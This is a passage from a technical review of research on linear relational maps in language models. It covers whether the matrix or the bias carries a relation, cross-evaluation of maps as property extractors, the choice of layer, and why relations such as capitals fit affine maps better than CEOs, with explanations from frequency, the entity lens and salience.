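The scale factor of 3 isn't independent of the results either, because Rohweder and colleagues chose it by inspecting an earlier version of the experiment, on the same 24 athletes and 12 countries, 7 of which are among the final 22. Their bias term also uses the scaled formula, so it includes the relation's own Jacobians at the reference subjects. Swapping the matrix therefore leaves some information about the relation in the bias.

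Over 500 redraws of the reference subjects for the bias, the hybrid did slightly worse on average than the intact map on every relation. It got 9.7 capitals instead of 10.7, 9.3 largest cities instead of 11.3, 17.3 positions instead of 18.3, and 20.4 sports instead of 22.0. The exact tie for capitals was therefore a bit lucky.

No other pair of relations in the dataset was suitable. The test requires two relations with the same subjects and working maps, and the currency map was right for only 1 of 10 countries. The mother and father relations would have been the hardest test. They share 748 subjects, and because every answer is a person's name, a bias could hardly separate the two relations by the kind of answer. But their maps almost never give the right name.

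A toy model is a partial example of such a case. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* trained small transformers on the family relations of invented people, so that the answer to every question is a person. Translations worked only for husbands and wives. Jacobian maps estimated from ten examples scored about as well as guessing among the candidates within the right family, which is right a third of the time. In a model that had learned to infer unseen facts about parents, a better method was to fit a matrix $M$ for each relation such that $s^\top M o$ is close to 1 for true pairs and 0 for false ones. This was over 95% accurate in the middle layers, and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave a usable one for "father". Here the relation is in the matrix, because there is no constant term. However, fitting these matrices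 took the facts about 1,250 people, and the Jacobian maps did not recover them.

In the theory of Ravfogel and colleagues, the matrix also carries the relation, by selecting the block of the subject's vector that holds the answer. Taken literally, the theory predicts that combining the matrix for largest city with the bias for capital gives the largest city. The same paper reports that affine readouts find answers in the subject states of five pretrained language models. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. But each readout has its own matrix and bias, so these scores are consistent with either one carrying the relation.

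### The map as a property extractor

The drop with the currency matrix suggests a third possibility, that the matrix is specific to a kind of answer but not to a single relation. Christ and colleagues make a similar argument about the whole map. In their view, a map for a food's country of origin is a map for "country of X", and it also works for cities and landmarks. They call the maps property extractors that "do not encode distinct relations".

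Their main evidence comes from a procedure called cross-evaluation. They apply the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation, and count how often it gives the right object for that other relation. For 47 relations this gives a 47-by-47 grid of scores, with each map's score on its own relation on the diagonal. Several off-diagonal scores exceed 0.7, whereas all of them would be close to zero if every map were specific to its relation.

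The pattern is clearer in a larger set of 79 relations, many of which Christ and colleagues designed to overlap. The high scores form blocks:

- In the country block, maps work across relations such as the country of a landmark and the country where people speak a language.
- In the gender block, the maps for occupations, personal characteristics and university degrees all score around 0.65 on each other's subjects. The occupation map does better on characteristics than the map made for them.
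- In the antonym block, the maps for adjectives and nouns are interchangeable to a large extent.
- In the identity block, the answer is already in the subject's name, as with theorems named after mathematicians, and any map that copies will do.

The scores are zero between blocks with no property in common. The blocks also appear in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, so they aren't specific to GPT-J.

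The country block is more persuasive than the gender block. Gender has only two possible answers here, so a map that always gave the more common one could also score well on several relations. Two relations, the color inside a fruit and the color outside it, come closer to a real test because they have the same subjects and similar answers but describe different parts of the fruit. The map for each scored about as well on the other relation as on its own. That fits the property view, but the scores were only around 0.3.

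Some of the blocks didn't turn out as Christ and colleagues expected. They had grouped several relations under "age", including one from an animal to its young and one from an occupation to whether the people in it are old or young, but none of the maps for these relations worked for the others. The answers "lamb" and "young" both have to do with age but otherwise have little in common. The relations about gender split into one group for roles and another for names. The property a map extracts therefore seems closer to a particular set of answers, read from a particular kind of subject, than to an abstract concept.

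On the original 47 relations the grid is mostly diagonal, as Christ and colleagues acknowledge. Both views predict this, since most of those relations have different kinds of answers. Cross-evaluation can distinguish the views only where two relations have the same kind of answer, and even there it can mislead. For example, the capital-city and largest-city relations share 18 countries in the dataset, and according to Rohweder and colleagues, the capital is also the largest city in half of them. A map that gave only capitals would therefore get about half of the largest cities right.

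### Compressing 47 maps into one

If many relations share a few properties, it should be possible to store their maps together in much less space. Christ and colleagues did this with tensor networks, which build a large table of numbers from several smaller ones. In their simpler design, the matrix for relation $R$ is

$$W_R = P_o^\top\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(R)\, T_k\Bigr) P_s$$

Here $P_s$ reduces the subject state from 4,096 numbers to, say, 50. The $T_k$ are small matrices that all relations share, and $P_o^\top$ expands the result back to 4,096 numbers. Only the weights $c_k(R)$ differ between relations, and the network computes them from the model's embedding of the relation. The subject vector has an extra entry, always equal to 1, so that the matrices can include the bias.

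With $K = 8$, the subject, relation and object projections have $4096 \times (50 + 8 + 50) = 442{,}368$ parameters and the small matrices have 20,000. Together, these are about 0.06% of the 788 million parameters in 47 separate matrices. On the training facts, networks with fewer than a million parameters were more faithful than low-rank matrices that Christ and colleagues trained separately for each relation.

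The compression is weaker evidence for the property view than it first appears, because it works on the original dataset, where few relations overlap. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps share some further structure. That structure could be quite general. Every map has to convert information from a middle layer into a form the decoder head can use, and much of that conversion may be the same whether the relation concerns capitals or instruments.

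A stricter test is to have the network produce a map for a relation it wasn't trained on. It can do this without any facts about the relation because the weights come from the relation's embedding. On 20 held-out relations from the extended dataset, it outperformed a baseline that always gives the most common answer in 15 cases and the Jacobian map in 12. It did well when the training set contained a relation so similar that its map would have worked unchanged, and failed otherwise. For a new relation about countries, it in effect returns the country map. The property view predicts this pattern, which is probably the best evidence for that view.

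Arithmetic is the exception. Christ and colleagues trained a network on three quarters of a set of 50 relations, such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3", and it was right 96% of the time on the remaining quarter. All 50 relations have numbers as answers, so a map that extracted only a coarse property such as "number" could not distinguish the answer to 13 plus 6 from the answer to 13 plus 7. Maps can therefore be very specific when the relations vary in a regular way and the training set covers that variation densely.

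### Do these findings apply to Jacobian maps?

Christ and colleagues trained their maps on the correct answers. Nothing in that training penalizes a map for also working on other subjects, so the maps could look less specific than the model is. If the model handled the country of a food differently from the country of a landmark, a Jacobian map would be more likely to show the difference.

Cross-evaluation also moves the matrix and the bias together, so it can't show which of them carries the property. The recombination experiment separates them, using Jacobian maps. A matrix from a relation with similar answers is nearly as good as the original, while one from a relation with different answers loses about half of the correct cities. This result agrees with the property view, but it comes from a single group of 22 countries.

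*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), a study of how words earlier in the prompt distort a model's answers, finds a similar gradation in attention heads. It measured how well interventions on heads chosen for one relation transfer to another. Compared with the average for the target relation, transfer was much higher between relations of the same subtype (+0.512), slightly higher within the same broad family (+0.069) and slightly lower between families (−0.054). The parts of the model that handle a relation are therefore also shared with some other relations but not all, although the paper studies heads rather than affine maps.

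## Which layer to read the subject from

The vector at "Davis" changes from layer to layer, so estimating a map requires choosing a layer to start from. If the layer is too low, the vector doesn't yet contain the information that Davis played the trumpet. If it is too high, attention has already copied that information to the end of the prompt, and the vector at "Davis" no longer affects the answer.

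Reading the subject from too low or too high a layer spoils the Jacobian. At the bottom of the model, the relation function $F$ includes the lookup that adds facts to the name. This lookup is largely arbitrary, because nothing in a musician's name determines the instrument, so the derivative at one name is a poor guide to another. After the last layer, no attention remains to carry information from "Davis" to "the", so the Jacobian is exactly zero and the map returns its bias for every musician.

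### Maps applied to the raw embedding

Hernandez and colleagues checked whether a map works from the identity of the word alone, for instance by associating the token "France" with "Paris". They tested their maps on the subject's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for the last subject token before any layer has run. The maps did poorly, so they mostly depend on enrichment, the information that the layers add to the subject's vector.

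The test is harsh when the subject is a person, since "Davis" has the same embedding for Miles Davis and the actor Viola Davis. If Hernandez and colleagues reused the maps from the middle layers, part of the drop may also come from a format mismatch, because a map made for states after layer 9 may not work on an embedding.

Some relations seem to need little enrichment. Hernandez and colleagues searched for the best layer for each of 46 relations, and it was the embedding itself for two of them, the gender of a first name and the year of a president's election. The gender of "Mary" is a fact about the word, so there is little to look up. The result for presidents is harder to explain, but faithfulness for that relation is only 0.52, and the search maximized causality, which favors low layers.

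### The collapse after layer 17

For athletes and their sports, GPT-J's subject states are linearly decodable from about layer 7 to layer 17 (out of 28), after which faithfulness drops sharply. For other relations, faithfulness also rises to a peak and then falls, except for those that don't score well at any layer.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model goes through a "mode switch". A hidden state has to both describe the current word and help predict the next one. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the next token after "Messi" is "plays", and information about soccer does little to help predict it. They argue that at some depth the hidden state has to serve prediction more than description, so the model erases the facts about Messi.

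To test this, they removed the words that express the relation, leaving a list of lines such as "LeBron James basketball" and "Roger Federer tennis" and ending with "Lionel Messi", so the sport was now the next token. The collapse disappeared, and faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

The state at "Messi" can't depend on words that come after it, so any difference in that state must come from the example lines, which lead the model to predict a sport right after a name. The test shows that whether a subject state can be decoded depends on both the layer's depth and what the model is about to predict at that position.

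But the test doesn't show that the model erases anything in ordinary prompts, because removing the relation words also changes the function that the map approximates. The last token of "Messi" is now the last token of the prompt, so the subject state and the object state are the same residual stream read at different layers. After the last layer the two states are identical, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix, the bias is zero, and the map is perfectly faithful whatever the model has done. Faithfulness therefore had to rise towards the last layer, with or without a mode switch.

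In ordinary prompts, the map also had to fail by the last layer, where its Jacobian is zero. Its failure as early as layer 17, about ten layers before the end, is more informative. Erasure of the sport at "Messi" would explain this, but so would attention having already copied the sport to the last position. After that, changes at "Messi" hardly affect the answer, so the Jacobian shrinks even if the sport is still fully encoded there.

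A fitted readout can distinguish between the two explanations because it doesn't need a path from the subject to the answer. In Llama 3.1, the probe that Valer and colleagues trained on the model's answers kept most of its F1 score in the last layers, although its probabilities often matched the model's less closely there.

This result suggests that "erases" may be too strong, because information can remain readable in late layers even if a Jacobian map can no longer recover it there. However, the result doesn't concern athletes in GPT-J, and some of the properties Valer and colleagues studied, such as the language of a sentence, remain useful for predicting the next word.

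### Why edits fail at lower layers than readouts

In GPT-J, causality starts to fall at lower layers than faithfulness, even though one would expect a map that is still faithful at some layer to have an inverse that gives a working edit there. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to leakage. The edit replaces the vector at a single position after a single layer, and by then attention may already have carried information about the old subject to later positions.

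A made-up example shows how this separates the two scores. Suppose attention copies the instrument from "Davis" to "the" in ten equal portions, one in each of layers 9 to 18, and that nothing is ever erased at "Davis". Now replace Miles Davis's state with Cat Stevens's real state after various layers:

| Replacement after layer | Portions of "trumpet" | Portions of "guitar" | Model's answer | Share of the slope that remains |
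|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 10 | guitar | 100% |
| 12 | 4 | 6 | guitar | 60% |
| 14 | 6 | 4 | trumpet | 40% |
| 18 | 10 | 0 | trumpet | 0% |

After layer 14 the replacement fails because six portions of "trumpet" outweigh four of "guitar". The Jacobian there is too small but still points in the right direction. A scale factor can correct its size, so the map may well remain faithful for a few more layers.

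The results for GPT-J support this account. The oracle, which pastes in the other subject's real state, also stops working in deeper layers, at about the same depth as the edit computed from the map. The real state contains no approximation error, so error in the map can't be the main cause of the decline. In a perfectly linear model, the computed edit would have an advantage over the oracle, because inverting a smaller slope gives a longer edit. This advantage doesn't appear in GPT-J, perhaps because every layer normalizes its input, which limits the effect of a longer edit.

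Chanin and colleagues avoided most of the leakage by editing the last subject token at every layer. They still found a trade-off when they compared concept directions taken from layers 10 to 21 of Llama 2 7B. Classification accuracy increased up to layer 19, but causality was highest for directions from the lower layers. GPT-J showed the same pattern.

They explain the accuracy result by saying that the MLPs in the lower layers haven't finished adding the relevant facts. They suspect the trade-off comes from using a single pair of layers for the subject and the object, and suggest combining directions from several. Their editing method may also contribute, because it adds the same direction at every layer, and a direction estimated at layer 19 may not suit the states in much lower layers, which attention also reads.

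### The layers researchers have used

Hernandez and colleagues' published layers for GPT-J range from the embedding to layer 11, with a median of 6. All of them are in the lower 40% of the model because the search maximized causality, and leakage lowers causality at higher layers. For athletes' sports, the published layer is 6, just below the range where the sweep found the relation decodable. The published faithfulness scores therefore don't show how well a map can perform when the subject state is taken from the best layer.

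Small differences between the published layers probably mean little. The search picked layer 3 for capitals and layer 10 for largest cities, although both relations map the same countries to cities. Causality is 0.99 for both. When scores are this close to the maximum, several layers may do almost equally well, and which one scores highest can be due to chance.

Later studies have mostly looked higher up:

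| Study | Model | Subject layers | Choice of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | GPT-J | embedding to 11 | highest causality for each relation |
| *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* | GPT-J | 3 to 9 | highest faithfulness for each relation |
| *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* | Llama-7B | 4 to 16 | highest faithfulness for each relation |
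| Chanin and colleagues | GPT-J | 14 | same for all relations |
| Chanin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 17 | same for all relations |
| Valer and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | middle of the model |
| Valer and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 13 | middle of the model |
| Rohweder and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | 5, 11, 14, 17, 20 or 23 | highest faithfulness for each relation |

Xia and Kalita stopped at layer 9 in GPT-J, while Hernandez and colleagues had chosen layer 10 for comparatives and superlatives and layer 11 for past tenses. Xia and Kalita's maps still reached 95% on word forms, which also suggests that the exact layer isn't critical for these relations.

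Merullo and colleagues measured faithfulness and causality at each layer of OLMo 7B. When the two peaked at different layers, they used the layer with higher causality because they wanted a single map per relation. That suits a study that relies mainly on causality, but someone who only wants to read out facts has no reason to accept a layer with lower faithfulness.

Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer for each relation by faithfulness alone. On OLMo 3 7B, layer 17, about halfway through the model, was best for 15 of the 28 relations. The best layers for the other 13 were spread across all five remaining candidates. The candidates included no layers between 14 and 17 or between 17 and 20, so the true optimum for many relations could be a layer or two away.

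The need to search extends beyond transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the method to Mamba, which carries information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention, and chose the layer by grid search. Maps from five examples exceeded 50% faithfulness on 10 of the 26 factual relations, compared with 11 for Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size. The study also found separate roles for the early-to-middle layers and the later ones, so this division doesn't seem to require attention.

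### Different properties appear at different depths

Valer and colleagues ran their probe on every layer of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. In Llama 3.1, the probe predicted the model's answers about a sentence's language and tense well from the early layers. Its score for whether the sentence was true, and for whether it stated a fact or an opinion, rose more gradually and peaked in the middle layers. Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern, except on the fact-or-opinion question, which the model answered nearly the same way for every sentence.

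Valer and colleagues also asked about truth with three pairs of answers: "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", and "Yes" and "No". The probe's score varied considerably between the pairs in Gemma 2, most in the early layers, but hardly varied at any layer in Llama 3.1. For a small model like Gemma 2, a middle layer therefore seems safer if the result is supposed to be about truth and not about a particular pair of words.

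These profiles come from a fitted probe, so they show where a property is readable, not where a Jacobian map would work. A Jacobian map also works only if the model is still using the subject state, which rules out late layers where a probe can succeed.

### The layer for the object

The map's output, which represents the object, also comes from a particular layer. Hernandez and colleagues always use the last layer, while Chanin and colleagues use layer 21 in Llama 2 7B and layer 20 in GPT-J. Chanin and colleagues' choice leaves only four layers between subject and object in Llama 2 and six in GPT-J.

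Their main comparison changed both the object layer and the treatment of objects with several tokens. To isolate the effect of the layer, they fixed the subject layer at 17 in Llama 2 and varied the object layer from 18 to 31, the last layer (counting from zero). Earlier object layers gave better results even for single-token objects, where averaging over tokens makes no difference. The gain was larger for objects with several tokens.

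One likely reason is that the map has fewer nonlinear layers to approximate. Another is that the last layers prepare the state for predicting one specific token, which may be an uninformative fragment if the name is long. But the object layer can't be too low, because attention first has to bring the fact to the last position.

An earlier object layer makes faithfulness harder to measure because the decoder head is trained on final-layer states. This may not be a serious obstacle, since Hernandez and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model's final prediction could be read from the last position well before the last layer.

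### Is one layer per model enough?

A single layer near the middle is probably adequate for reading out facts for most relations. Chanin and colleagues used one pair of layers for every relation and still reached an average accuracy of 0.81 in both models. The sport relation in GPT-J also works across a range of about ten layers. A lower layer is safer for edits at a single position, so using one layer for both purposes is a compromise.

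None of these studies reports how much average faithfulness would fall if every relation used the same layer. Rohweder and colleagues fixed layer 17 for their relation-independent readout, but they concede that this doesn't establish robustness, since a different layer could affect relations differently. Both choices distort comparisons between relations. Tuning the layer for each relation inflates the scores of relations with few test subjects, while fixing it can make a relation look nonlinear only because the model adds or passes on its facts at an unusual depth.

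## Why some relations fit an affine map and others do not

The Jacobian map reproduces 95% of the past tenses that GPT-J gets right, but only 6% of the company CEOs. Researchers have attributed such differences to the number of possible answers, how often the training data mentions the facts, and how strongly the subject state evokes the answer. Some of the difference may come from the method, since Valer and colleagues found linear structure that a Jacobian map had missed. The explanations below therefore concern the map's scores, whether a low score comes from the relation or from the method.

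### Very large answer sets

Hernandez and colleagues suspect that some answer sets, such as the names of people or companies, are too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, so it uses a more complicated procedure that may involve several layers. If we group their 46 GPT-J scores by the number of distinct answers in the dataset, we get:

| Distinct answers | Relations | Average faithfulness | Lowest | Highest |
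|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 18 | 19 | 0.71 | athlete, position (0.42) | occupation, gender (0.98) |
| 21 to 44 | 14 | 0.54 | Pokémon, evolution (0.15) | country, largest city (0.92) |
| 51 to 95 | 8 | 0.64 | task, tool (0.29) | adjective, comparative (0.98) |
| 100 or more | 5 | 0.18 | company, CEO (0.06) | superhero, person (0.44) |

All five relations with at least 100 answers score below 0.5, as the hypothesis predicts. The relations with 51 to 95 answers score higher on average than those with 21 to 44, but only because they include antonyms, comparatives, superlatives and past tenses, which average 0.89. The other four in that group average 0.40, and without the word relations the averages would fall steadily as the answer sets grow. So the size of the answer set seems to matter for names and things but not for relations between words. A small answer set doesn't guarantee a good map.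 The relations for playing positions and product makers have only 14 and 30 answers, but they score 0.42 and 0.31.

The count is also a poor measure of what the model has to tell apart, because it can't exceed the number of facts in the dataset. Capitals are in the second row because the dataset has 24 countries, but GPT-J has presumably learned many more capitals.

Rohweder and colleagues use a different measure, the average number of subjects per answer. In OLMo 3 7B, this measure had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with faithfulness over 28 relations, which is not statistically significant. In eight of these relations, nearly every subject has its own answer, and faithfulness ranges from 0.05 for CEOs to 0.92 for largest cities.

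Having many possible answers does not necessarily prevent a linear readout either. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on invented facts with 4,096 possible answers, assigned to subjects at random. Once the vectors had enough dimensions, a linear map fitted for each relation recovered the answers for held-out subjects almost perfectly. In their construction, going from 24 answers to 968 requires only slightly more than twice as many dimensions.

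When a model with 16 relations had too few dimensions, about 80% of its errors were answers to a different question about the right subject, like naming someone's father when asked for the mother. A shortage of dimensions in the model can't directly explain the CEO result, because GPT-J answers those questions correctly and only the map fails.

Relations with many possible answers tend to have rare answers. "Caroline Bright", the name of Will Smith's mother, occurs 48 times in GPT-J's training data, while "Australia" occurs about 3.6 million times. Comparatives such as "bigger" are an exception, because they are numerous but common. The number of answers may therefore matter less than how often they occur in the training data.

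### How often the training data mentions the fact

Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and the order in which the models processed it. They searched roughly 2 trillion tokens of training text for about 10,000 subjects and objects from 24 factual relations. They counted one co-occurrence each time a subject and its object appeared in the same sequence, the stretch of text that the model processes at once. The search took about a day on 900 processors.

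Counting by sequence matters because training splits long documents, so two names in the same document may never appear in the same sequence. It also gives the count at any point in training. Merullo and colleagues used this to estimate maps for eight checkpoints (saved versions) of each OLMo model, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J they had only whole-document counts, but the two kinds of count agreed closely on the final OLMo checkpoint.

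The correlation with causality was 0.82 for average co-occurrence, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. How often a subject and object such as "France" and "Paris" appear together therefore seems to matter more than how often either appears.

The average causality of relations was above 0.9 when they had more than about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

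Relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the model's eventual training data, already had good maps at that point, so good maps don't appear only late in training. But the checkpoints can't separate the effect of frequency from that of a relation's other properties. Countries and their largest cities, for example, were common from the start, and they also differ from companies and their CEOs in many other ways.

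A high count is also not necessary for a linear representation. Merullo and colleagues write in their abstract that linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold, but they state in their conclusion that relations below it will not have such maps. The evidence supports only the claim in the abstract.

Greater accuracy on frequent relations is probably not the only reason they have better maps. Causality correlated with accuracy at 0.74 in OLMo-7B, and by the end of training the two scores differed by 11 percentage points on average, but the gap was much larger for some rare relations. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, while causality was only 44%, and a star and its constellation co-occurred just 21 times on average. Products and their makers, another rare relation, showed a similar gap. At some earlier checkpoints, causality was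 higher than accuracy. For foods and their countries of origin, causality had reached 65% when accuracy was 42%.

Stars may be a special case because a name like "rho01 Cnc" ends in an abbreviation of its constellation, Cancer, so the model may not need to have seen the star and constellation named together. More generally, counting how often two names appear together is only useful if text that mentions both tends to state the fact. For eight commonsense relations, the correlation with causality fell to 0.42. One of these facts links "researching history" to "historian", and a model can learn what a historian is without seeing that exact phrase.

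*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that next-token prediction can produce linear structure under certain conditions on the probabilities, and that gradient descent favors this structure even when those conditions don't hold. These effects are general, so they don't explain why capitals and CEOs end up so different. Merullo and colleagues propose frequency as the missing factor.

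### Estimating frequency from the map

If frequency and map quality are correlated, we should be able to estimate frequency from map quality. This would be useful for models whose weights are public but whose training data is not. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how often a term occurs. One version used only the language model's accuracy and the probability it assigned to the right answer. The other also used the faithfulness and causality of the relation's map. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

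For objects in relations that the random forest had not seen, the version with map scores was right about 70% of the time. Its typical error was a factor of about 8, compared with 67 for the version without them. Merullo and colleagues then trained on one language model and tested on the other:

| Count to predict | Tested on | With map scores | Without map scores | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
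| Object | GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Subject and object together | OLMo-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The map scores help most in predicting the frequency of the object alone, even though co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with causality. Merullo and colleagues point out that most co-occurrence counts are close to the average, so it is hard to do better than guessing the average.

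Some individual predictions are far off. For the star Arcturus, the random forest estimated that its constellation, Boötes, occurs 974,550 times, but the true count is 2,817. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The method can give a rough idea of how common a kind of fact was in the training data, but it isn't reliable for a particular name.

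### The Jacobian lens and the entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues look for the explanation in the subject's representation. Their tool is a variant of the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed to show what a hidden state disposes a model to say. For each layer $\ell$ they compute one matrix,

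$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\; t,\; t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final-layer state at the same position or a later one. The average runs over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 varied prompts. To read a hidden state, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the decoder head.

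Averaging over many unrelated prompts removes the influence of any particular question, and without a constant term nothing pushes the output towards a particular category, such as capitals or instruments. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The top word in the lens at several layers was "orange", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the sentence.

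The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues is narrower. It takes Jacobians at entities of one type, such as countries, in the prompt "{} is known for". There are two versions. For an entity with subject state $s$ and reference entities with states $s_i$, they are

$$\text{noncontrastive: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i s, \qquad \text{contrastive: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i (s - s_i)$$

The contrastive version brings out what distinguishes an entity from the reference entities, so its results depend on which references are used. For 61 French speakers, the median rank of the token "French" was 47 when all eight reference people were non-French. It was 665 when all eight were French, because subtracting the French references removed most of the information the lens was supposed to find. The corresponding ranks in the noncontrastive version were 64 and 55.

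To score a relation, Rohweder and colleagues ask OLMo 3 7B the relation's question about each subject in the usual way and record its answer. They then find that answer's rank among all tokens under the entity lens. The relation's score is the negative median log rank, so higher is better. The median rank is about 7 for capitals and about 32,000 for CEOs.

Over 28 relations, the contrastive score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The lens contains nothing about the relation. The score uses the relation only to get the model's answer, so computing it requires asking the model the question but not estimating the relation's map.

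Two obvious confounds don't explain the result. The average number of subjects per answer is almost unrelated to the lens score, so controlling for it raised the correlation to 0.76. Rohweder and colleagues also estimated how readily OLMo produces each answer token in general, by averaging the token's log probability after ten neutral openings. This estimate had little connection with faithfulness, and controlling for both factors gave a correlation of 0.78. Leaving out all relations about any one type of subject, such as people, kept the correlation between 0.70 and 0.80.

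Even so, 28 relations is a small sample, and the strong correlation depends on a correction to just two of them. Both involve years, and the map had scored perfectly on them by predicting a space. The correction is clearly right, but without it the correlation would have been a modest 0.42.

### The relations that deviate

The relations furthest from a straight line fitted to the 28 points are at the two extremes of answer-set size. The maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs are less faithful than their lens scores predict, by 0.38, 0.30 and 0.26. The maps for the gender of a name, a person's university and a landmark's continent are more faithful than predicted, by 0.24 to 0.29.

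The number of possible answers can make a large difference to faithfulness, even when two relations have almost the same lens score. The model's answer typically ranks about 4,400th in the lens for an athlete's position and 5,100th for a person's father, but faithfulness is 0.61 for positions and 0.07 for fathers. The map's bias can raise all 14 positions above the rest of the vocabulary, so a weak signal from the subject may be enough to pick one. For fathers, the same weak signal has to distinguish one name from nearly a thousand.

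Universities don't belong in this group, because their high score comes from the shared first token "University". For the other relations, the pattern supports a weaker form of the original hypothesis, in which a large answer set makes any weakness in the subject's signal more harmful but doesn't necessarily make the model's computation nonlinear.

### Seven models

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the comparison on six more models, and included the logit lens. The table shows each score's rank correlation with faithfulness.

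| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Noncontrastive entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The entity lens predicts faithfulness to some extent in every model, and neither version of it is reliably better. But the logit lens, which needs no Jacobians, has the highest correlation in Qwen3 8B and GPT-J and about matches the entity lens in Mistral. The correlation is also weakest in GPT-J, the model in which Hernandez and colleagues first found the large differences between relations.

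This is stronger evidence against the entity lens as a tool than against the idea behind it. The logit lens doesn't use any information about the relation either, so its success in some models also suggests that much depends on what the subject state already contains.

The wording of the neutral prompt is a bigger concern. On Qwen3 8B, "{} is known for" initially gave a correlation of only 0.34. Rohweder and colleagues found that subject states at the start of a prompt had unusually large norms, and adding a line break before the name raised the correlation to 0.66. Across the eight prompts they tried, the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.73. Their technical reason for the line break is good, but they looked for that reason after seeing a low result.

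Rohweder and colleagues also tried Geva and colleagues' measure of enrichment, the share of subject-related words among a state's top tokens. Its correlation with faithfulness was close to zero or negative in all seven models. Evidently the particular answer has to be prominent among the related facts in a subject state, and having many such facts isn't enough.

### Frequency and the entity lens on the same model

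OLMo 3's training data is public too, so Rohweder and colleagues could compare both explanations on the same 28 relations. They counted the documents that mention each subject, each object, and both.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Noncontrastive entity lens | 0.77 |
| Contrastive entity lens | 0.74 |
| Documents with the object | 0.57 |
| Share of the subject's documents that also mention the object (pooled) | 0.55 |
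| Documents with both | 0.46 |
| Documents with the subject | 0.14 |

The entity lens does better than any of the counts, but the difference is uncertain because there are only 28 relations. With that many, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.87, and a correlation of 0.57 has one of roughly 0.25 to 0.78.

The counts are also at a disadvantage because they match literal names anywhere in a document, while the lens score comes from the same model as the faithfulness score and uses the exact token that the map has to produce. Matching names can be noisy, as *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) shows. A search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the animal and the football team, while a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that only refer to "the team". With a case-insensitive search for names and aliases, the share of relevant results fell to 27% for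 long result lists. With the paper's own method, which first identifies who or what each mention refers to, the share stayed above 97%.

Co-occurrence does much worse here than the 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues found, and worse than the frequency of the object alone. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Merullo and colleagues predicted causality instead of faithfulness, followed the models through training and counted co-occurrences in shorter stretches of text. But the new result makes it doubtful that co-occurrence is always the best measure.

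It also shows a gap in the controls for the entity lens. Faithfulness was unrelated to OLMo's general tendency to produce an answer token but clearly related to the number of documents that contain the object, so controlling for that tendency doesn't control for the document count.

### Salience

Rohweder and colleagues favor salience as the explanation, meaning that a map works better the more readily the model recalls the object when given the subject. To measure salience without the lens, they let OLMo continue "{} is best known for" and "Here are some facts about {}. First," for 90 tokens each, and checked whether the text mentioned the right object. OLMo mentioned the country for 96% of cities, the capital for 29% of countries, and the mother for 10% of people.

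Over the 14 relations they tested, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens put the right object in its top five, which supports their reading of the lens. Faithfulness is a more direct test of the explanation itself, and their published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.70 between it and the rate. That correlation is far from perfect. For example, OLMo spontaneously mentioned the largest city for only 21% of countries, but the map for that relation scores 0.92.

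A harder test is to compare facts within one relation. If salience makes a map work, the map should do better on people known largely for the instrument they play. Rohweder and colleagues compared how highly the lens and the relation's map ranked the answer for each subject. The median correlation over relations was only 0.24, and for universities it was −0.40. They blame ambiguous names and uninformative first tokens. These problems are real, but the median is low across the whole dataset, so salience explains differences between relations much better than differences between facts within a relation.

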